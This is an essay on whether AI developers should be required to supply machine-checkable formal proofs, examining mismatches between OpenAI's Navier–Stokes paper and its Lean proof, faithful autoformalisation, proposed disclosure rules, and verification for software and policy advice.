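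The Lean proof assumes one more derivative than the paper because it adds up a series differently. Both proofs split *F* into waves and solve the equation for each wave separately, which loses one power of the frequency. In the paper, four extra derivatives minus that one power leave terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses an existing result that applies only to terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power, so it has to assume five extra derivatives.

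The paper's own count seems right, since any power above two is enough in two dimensions. The weaker Lean bound doesn't affect the final theorem, because the Lean lemma assumes that *F* has derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who wanted to use Lemma 8.6 for a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives would have to rely on the paper's unformalised proof.

Their other, more substantial example comes late in the paper, where OpenAI shows that two solutions with the same data must be identical. This requires bounding a term that involves the difference between the solutions' pressures. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the velocities in a certain region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes, so neither bound follows directly from the other.

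The paper and the code also prove their bounds differently. The paper cites a textbook theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a special case that is much easier to prove, and makes up the difference with another inequality. Bastounis and colleagues don't explain this choice, but they probably made it because formalising the cited theorem would have taken more work.

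If so, the 17 hours measure how long GPT-6 Astra took to produce some Lean proof of the theorem. Translating every lemma of the paper as written would probably have taken longer, because the system could not have chosen arguments that are easy in Lean. A rule requiring a Lean proof that matches the written one would impose a higher capability tax than a rule requiring any Lean proof.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem can therefore rest on the Lean proof, but the paper still needs refereeing like any other.

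How much this matters depends on how the paper is used. A mathematician can safely cite the theorem if the Lean statement accurately expresses it. But anyone who wants to learn the method, borrow a lemma from the proof, or train a model on such papers needs the written proof to be right.

The two discrepancies are differences of detail in a proof of more than 120 pages, and Bastounis and colleagues think there are probably others. They used GPT-6 Astra to help look for discrepancies. It described each of these two in about three minutes, although they had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation. They then had to check its findings by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. OpenAI could run similar comparisons on its own papers before publishing them, and at least correct any prose that overstates what the code proves.

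### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. It starts from a definition that may define nothing. Suppose a textbook gives a long list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, *p*. It then defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation

> *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

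has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. It sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The remark is trivial, but only if *N* exists. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *N* and *r* are undefined, and on their account a faithful translator must refuse to translate the passage. So the translator has to find out whether *N* exists. Their theorem states that when there are at least nine unknowns, no algorithm can do this correctly for every polynomial, even with help from a device that solves the halting problem. (The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can answer it in every case.)

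With that device, the translator could check whether the equation has a solution for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This search would eventually find *N* if it exists. Otherwise it would run for ever, and the translator would never know to give up.

With more complicated definitions of the same kind, the difficulty rises without limit through a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. On this basis, they claim that semantically faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of that hierarchy.

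The theorem is sound, but it implies much less about practice than the claim suggests. It applies to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible passage. It does not cover a translator that may sometimes reply "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues expect to announce work on translators that produce only faithful translations. Human referees have no procedure that settles every case either. Theorem proving is also undecidable in general, yet AI systems prove many theorems.

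One can also question their definition of a faithful translation. A translator can write down what the author assumed without knowing whether *N* exists, by making its existence an explicit hypothesis or a claim still to be proved. If the claim is false, the attempt to prove it will fail and expose the textbook's mistake. This seems closer to what a careful human translator would do than refusing to translate.

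The actual differences in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the system's only goal was a proof that Lean would accept, and they have nothing to do with undecidable problems. Data on how often translations go wrong would be more informative than the theorem, but there isn't much. AlphaProof's translator had a 60% success rate on olympiad problems, but it is much older than the systems of late 2026.

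The example does point to a practical hazard. To keep definitions simple, mathlib often assigns a default value to something that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Its function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues use it to translate the passage for the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. This polynomial has a zero for every *n*, namely *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so *N* doesn't exist. With `sInf`, though, *N* becomes 0 and *r* becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

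Using `Nat.find` instead would have caught the error. It also returns the smallest natural number with a given property, but Lean requires a proof that such a number exists.

### When the statement itself is wrong

A Lean proof that departs from the written argument still proves the theorem, but if the formal statement doesn't match the theorem, the user has only a correct proof of a different statement.

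The Navier–Stokes theorem would be easy to misstate in Lean. It requires the external force to stay smooth throughout. A Lean statement that left out this condition would look almost the same, but it would allow a force that itself becomes infinite. Showing that such a force can make a fluid blow up would not be a significant result, and the proof could be much shorter.

Definitions are harder to check than statements, because an error can be several files away from the theorem it affects. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the results. Jack McCarthy checked a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the parts of the algebraic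 geometry section that worked were exactly those already in mathlib.

These forum comments cover two parts of a large project, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But they show how bad the result can be when AI systems do most of the checking for faithfulness, as they did here. Some of the project's researchers later worked on *AutoformBench*, where experts wrote the Lean statements.

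People who know the field and can read Lean therefore have to compare the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, with the original problem. This is far less work than refereeing the proof. For OpenAI's ten results from August, a reader would have to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. But somebody still has to make the comparison and record it. The review status published with those results indicated only that AI agents had reviewed them.

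The Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium problems, concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. Its first part asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically consistent, and OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October 2026. A committee of five outside physicists then checked little beyond whether the Lean formalisation matched the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. The committee published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page prose proof, which its members did not claim to fully understand.

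This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it relies heavily on five people whom OpenAI chose. Stating in Lean what it means for a Yang–Mills theory to exist takes far more definitions than stating the Riemann hypothesis, and few people know both the physics and Lean. Since the code is public, others can repeat the comparison, and the result will be more reliable once some of them have.

Provers can make such checks easier. One reader of *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* remarks that statements are much easier to revise when proofs take less work. A reviewer who doubts a new definition can ask a prover to show that the definition covers the standard examples and excludes the standard counterexamples. For the definition of *N* above, the reviewer would ask for a proof that the set is not empty. The prover would fail, and could use the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* to prove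 in a couple of lines that the set is empty.

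## Should checkable formats be required?

Readers benefit greatly when an AI developer supplies a formal proof, but until now developers have decided which of their results get one.

### What mathematicians have asked for

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Most of the proofs were still unpublished. The company had approached several academics about joining an external advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, explains that its nine members are unpaid and, apart from ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions.

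The group consulted mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual practice of preprint, peer review and talks, and doesn't ask for a formal proof. For results that nobody yet understands, it recommends that "as far as possible, a proof released by an AI lab should be formalized". Where that would cause "unacceptable delays", "the formalization status of the paper should be clearly stated". A lab might say that the Lean proof is complete except for some standard results that mathematicians already accept.

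The group also wants a readable version of each proof, and suggests machine-readable links between the prose and the Lean code. Such links would make it easier to find mismatches like the ones in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Labs should also publish the time and estimated cost behind each result, and the number of comparable problems their models failed to solve. If they listed the cost of formalisation separately, outsiders could calculate at least part of the capability tax.

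The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It advises mathematicians to help reviewers by "providing formal proofs where feasible and appropriate". It also says professional organisations should hold automated results to suitable standards, which might include "requiring human descriptions of central arguments" and "insisting on formal verification when appropriate". The declaration doesn't specify when formal verification is appropriate, so both supporters and opponents of a mandate could sign it.

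Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October were similarly cautious, concluding that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice" (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). Authors remain responsible for their claims even after a formal check.

Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes a more ambitious hope, held by some in the field, that a proof checker will confirm every mathematical result before publication. The binding rules that preprint servers and prizes have adopted do not require this. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked language model output to the preprint server arXiv risk a year's suspension. But arXiv acts on evidence such as invented references or instructions the model left in the text, so a wrong proof with real references could easily escape the penalty.

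*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) summarises the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules, which don't mention Lean. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and International Business Times reports that any award for the Riemann hypothesis will come only after formal verification is complete. If so, formal verification is now necessary in practice to win this prize, though not sufficient.

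### The argument for going further

The case for a binding rule has four premises:

1. AI proofs that nobody has checked are costly to trust.
2. A formal proof removes most of that cost.
3. Having to supply one reduces a system's capability only slightly, or increases it.
4. Developers won't supply enough formal proofs unless somebody makes them.

The burden of establishing trust is the easiest of these to defend. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who heads computer science at Oxford, points out in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that inaccurate AI drafts are easy to produce and that their errors are likely to spread as new results build on them. The developer skips the checking and leaves it to other people. A human author has usually understood the argument and will answer questions about it, which a lab can't do for a proof that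 nobody on its staff understands.

Still, mathematicians don't have to trust results they never use. When Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of OpenAI's October manuscripts, he thought only seven were relevant. If a careful review takes 20 hours, reviewing all thirty would take 600 hours, but reviewing the seven would take only 140, and each review could wait until its result mattered. On these numbers, formalising all thirty is worthwhile only if each manuscript takes the equivalent of less than about 4.7 hours (140/30) of a reviewer's time.

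That threshold applies when each useful result needs only one review. If five groups each check a result before relying on it, the reviewing takes five times as long, whereas they can all rerun the same Lean proof. Formal proof is therefore worth the effort for results with many users but not for results with none, though nobody knows in advance how many users a result will have.

### Correctness without understanding

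The Riemann hypothesis case shows how little effort the technical part of trust now takes. A reader of *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), a blog post about the Navier–Stokes announcement, worried that a million lines of Lean might contain an axiom that assumed the result. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. On the day Alpöge released the proof, Sutherland posted that he had run the command on its five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities added that they had run their checkers on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could do no harm.

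People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told a Stanford symposium that this is "still going to be a human activity". A formal proof therefore saves readers less work on a theorem about new objects than it would on the Riemann hypothesis.

Many mathematicians have a deeper reservation, because correctness isn't the main thing they want from a proof. Terence Tao said at the same symposium that the right measure was "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). In an earlier Lean community (2025) forum discussion, he observed that a machine-generated proof can pass every test and yet lack "the penumbra of additional insight and understanding" that comes with human work. By October he was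 warning that further optimising problem-solving alone was "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long run, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports.

James Maynard, a Fields medallist, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from AI. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting it before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Michael Freedman, also a Fields medallist, imagined AI certificates for theorems that mathematicians care about but don't understand, and called the prospect one of the "most fascinating and exciting events".

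These are good reasons to want more than a formal proof, but they don't show that requiring one is a mistake. Tao's point about machine-generated proofs applies to AI prose too, and a long natural-language proof that nobody can follow doesn't give the reader understanding or certainty. It also makes sense to know that a proof is correct before spending months trying to understand it. Two days after Alpöge's release, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation of its methods. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit want universities to give credit for such work when they hire and promote people.

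The bigger danger is that a developer will treat Lean as a substitute for explanation. A commenter on Woit's post predicted that OpenAI might see no need to explain its proof if it had been verified in Lean. Alpöge released only a four-page note and the Lean code, which would have fully satisfied a formal requirement. Woit wanted labs to explain how their agents found a result whether or not they had formalised it. Anyone who wants both certainty and understanding therefore has to ask for both, as AGMAI does.

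### Who can afford to formalise

On problems that mathlib can express, the best systems now seem to lose little capability when their output must be formally verifiable, though the models of 2025 lost an enormous amount. For example, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its AI had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the "unit distance" problem, a geometry question he posed in 1946. Within a week, the disproof was in Lean, except for two results that mathlib lacked. Within five weeks, another AI system had formalised it with nothing assumed. *After Leiden*, in CMS Notes, reports that this system wrote more than a million lines in three weeks, while people had taken nine years to write mathlib's two and a third million.

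Fields and people differ widely from the average. Buzzard warned the Stanford symposium that AI systems might fill the gaps in formal libraries with wrong definitions. Formalising by hand takes about a week per textbook page, which puts people who do it at a large disadvantage to a lab. If journals required Lean from everyone, a doctoral student in a field that formal libraries cover poorly would have much more work to do than OpenAI.

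A universal rule could also change what people study. The Leiden Declaration warns that research questions may gain priority because of "their amenability to automated mathematics". If formal proofs were required, topics that mathlib covers well would become safer choices for anyone who needs a publication. The declaration also notes that AI developers use formal libraries as training data, sometimes for models with military or surveillance applications. Mathematicians who object to those applications might reasonably resent a rule that required them to produce more training data.

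These objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only AI developers who release proofs that nobody understands. The rule could also accept a formal proof that explicitly assumes a few published results. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture would then have qualified after about a week, and the other million lines could have come later.

### Would developers do it anyway?

One argument against a rule is that developers already have good reasons to formalise. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results both came with Lean proofs. A lab that wrongly claims to have proved a famous theorem will damage its reputation.

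The October release is evidence in the other direction. It came a week after AGMAI asked for formal proofs as far as possible, and fewer than half of its main results had them. A week was too short to formalise the rest, so this doesn't prove that advice fails. But it suggests that developers formalise their most famous results first. An obscure result gets less attention from the public and probably from referees, so a mistake in it is less embarrassing to the developer and less likely to be caught.

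It is harder to say who could enforce a rule. One reader of Woit's post wrote of AI companies, "We simply have no leverage over them", and another replied that the companies need customers who trust them. Journals have power over academics, whose careers depend on publication, but OpenAI released its manuscripts without any journal. A rule that applied only to journals would mostly bind academics, who are least able to meet it. Independent repositories may be a better place to start. AGMAI wants labs to deposit their results in repositories that no lab controls, and these could refuse any submission that doesn't state whether a formal proof exists.

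### Four possible rules

| Rule | Who bears most of the burden | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal search only | Developers whose systems reason in prose | Proofs found in prose, even if a complete Lean version exists |
| A formal proof with every published claim | Small groups, and anyone working in a field that mathlib covers poorly | True results that nobody has formalised |
| A formal proof or an "unverified" label | Readers, who have to check the labelled results themselves | Nothing |
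| A formal statement with spot checks of the argument | Authors, who write the statement, and reviewers, who check the samples | Claims about objects that nobody has defined in Lean |

Requiring formal search makes little sense as a way to protect readers. They would gain nothing, because the kernel checks a proof the same way however the system found it. A Lean file also doesn't show how the proof was found, so an inspector would need the developer's records to enforce the rule. The rule would also ban the method of several leading Lean provers, which sketch their proofs in prose first.

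Requiring a formal proof with every published claim gives readers the clearest guarantee, but it would have held back most of OpenAI's October results. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage an accepted error does, as in the earlier break-even example.

A label takes the developer one line of text and is hard to fake, since anyone who doubts a claimed Lean proof can run it. But labels work only if people act on them. If most new results are labelled "unverified", readers may start to ignore the label, as they do cookie notices. An intermediate label for proofs that are formal except for a few listed results would help. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture would have gone through all three labels in five weeks. AGMAI recommends something close to this rule but encourages formalising more strongly.

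Spot checks take little time, but they are bad at finding a single mistake in a proof. If one step of a 200-step proof is wrong and a reviewer checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 10%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check 190 steps. Reviewers can do better by choosing the steps that look hardest, but this helps less with an AI author than with a human one, because AI prose looks equally convincing when it is wrong.

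Spot checks are much better at testing a developer. If 10% of a developer's results are wrong and reviewers check 30 of them completely, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad result. A repository could then demand formal proofs from any developer that failed such an audit. Similarly, arXiv can't examine every paper closely, so it deters carelessness by suspending those it catches.

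For now, labels and audits together seem the best general rule, because they add little work and exclude nothing. Requiring formal proof is easier to justify when nobody understands the argument and other people want to build on it.

### One developer or all of them

A requirement is a competitive handicap when it slows one developer, its rivals can ignore it, and customers or the public reward whoever is first or cheapest. Take OpenAI's figures for Navier–Stokes, which were 88 hours of search and 17 hours of Lean, and invent a rival that needs 95 hours to find a proof:

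- **Only OpenAI has to formalise.** It finishes after 105 hours. The rival announces after 95 and gets the credit, although it found the proof seven hours later.
- **Both have to formalise, and both need 17 hours.** OpenAI finishes after 105 hours and the rival after 112. The requirement delays the news but doesn't change who wins.
- **Both have to formalise, and the rival needs only 8 hours.** The rival finishes after 103 hours and wins.

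A rule that requires every developer to use checkable formats removes the disadvantage of being careful, but it still favors whoever is better at Lean. It would also favor labs whose mathematicians work in fields that Lean's libraries already cover well. Developers could reduce these differences by sharing libraries of definitions instead of each writing its own.

A format requirement has to cover all the serious competitors, but a rule from an American regulator wouldn't bind Huawei or DeepSeek. In October, eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance at Tsinghua University to build AI for mathematics, including proof formalisation, and hope to involve more than 1,000 scientists. Making checkable formats a condition of publishing in international journals or repositories would reach developers in both countries, as long as they still want academic recognition.

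Some developers would not be at a disadvantage even if they alone followed such a rule. If customers will pay more for checked results, a company like Harmonic can gain from formalising everything it sells. Mandates matter most where formal proof benefits readers but the developer can't recover the cost from them.

### Software with a specification

Computer programs are the most obvious place to extend the argument. The 2025 version of *Position*, by Yang, Poesia and colleagues, applies its case for formal reasoning to verifying software. Engineers already use formal verification on some processors, flight-control systems and cryptographic code, where a bug can be catastrophic.

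Dafny is a programming language designed for this. A programmer writes a specification, which says what the program must achieve, along with the program itself and any hints that the verifier needs to prove that one meets the other. This program finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
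{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The two lines `requires` and `ensures` are the specification. They mean that if the list isn't empty, no number in it will be larger than the answer *m*. The `invariant` lines are hints for the proof. The second one is the claim that *m* is at least as large as each of the first *k* numbers. Dafny checks that this is true when the loop starts and that each pass keeps it true. When the loop ends, *k* equals the length of the list, so *m* is at least as large as every number in it.

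Dafny turns each of these checks into a logical formula and gives it to an automatic solver. This saves the programmer from writing most of the proof, but the user has to trust more software than with Lean, which relies on a small kernel. The solver can also fail to prove something true, and then the programmer has to add more hints.

The specification above has a hole in it. If someone added the line `m := m + 1` at the end of the program, Dafny would still accept it, because a number one larger than the maximum is also at least as large as everything in the list. The author has to add a second condition, that *m* is one of the numbers in the list:

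```dafny
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
```

A Lean statement can also fail to capture what was intended, but the problem is greater for software. The Riemann hypothesis has one well-known statement, while a web browser has thousands of intended behaviours, many of them unwritten, and its users would disagree about some of them. A mandate for verified software would therefore have to specify which properties need proof, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own data".

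The premise about the capability tax also changes for software, because programmers can easily test their work by running it, an option mathematicians lack. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 1,000 random tests will almost certainly reveal it. AI developers can also use such tests as a training reward, so exact feedback from a verifier probably adds less for code than it does when the alternative is a fallible grader of prose.

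Tests often miss rare failures. If a bug affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. That may be acceptable in a photo editor, whose users will seldom encounter the bug, but not in cryptographic code, where an attacker will search for an input that triggers it. A proof covers every input the specification allows, so there is a good case for requiring one for small, critical components with a clear specification, but a weak case for most other software.

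### Advice without a specification

Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to charge drivers $5 to enter the centre. Drivers now make 100,000 trips a day at an average cost of $20. The system assumes that a 1% rise in the cost of a trip reduces the number of trips by 0.4%. The $5 charge raises the cost by 25%, so trips fall by 10% to 90,000 and the city collects $450,000 a day.

Lean can check this calculation, but the hard part is knowing how drivers will respond. If the true response is 0.1% instead of 0.4%, trips fall by only 2.5%, and the charge barely reduces traffic. An adviser who assumed 0.1% could supply an equally valid formal proof. The two proofs don't contradict each other, because each shows only what follows from its own assumption. The city needs evidence about drivers to choose between them.

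Even perfect evidence wouldn't produce a specification for good advice. Some residents want less traffic, some want the revenue, and some think the charge is unfair to people who can't afford it and have no bus. Someone could write a formula that weights each of these concerns and then prove that a $5 charge scores highest, but residents would then disagree about the weights. Mathematicians generally agree on what a conjecture says before anyone proves it, whereas residents would have to settle most of their argument just to agree on what to prove.

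The case for a mandate therefore fails at its second premise. Trusting unchecked policy advice may be very risky, but a formal proof would remove little of that risk. The capability tax could also be severe, since a system limited to what it had proved would have to leave out most of what the city needs to know. Worse, it might give the city a long list of verified calculations that looked more authoritative than the guesses they rested on.

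Better training might still help indirectly if skill at formal proof carried over to this kind of judgment. The Leiden Declaration identifies that as an assumption behind much of the industry's interest in mathematics. Even if the assumption is true, it gives developers a reason to train on formal proofs but gives a regulator no way to check the advice.

Some public decisions have a specification. If a city gives disabled residents a discount and its rules state exactly who counts as disabled, a programmer can prove that the payment software follows those rules. People would still have to debate whether the city should offer the discount.
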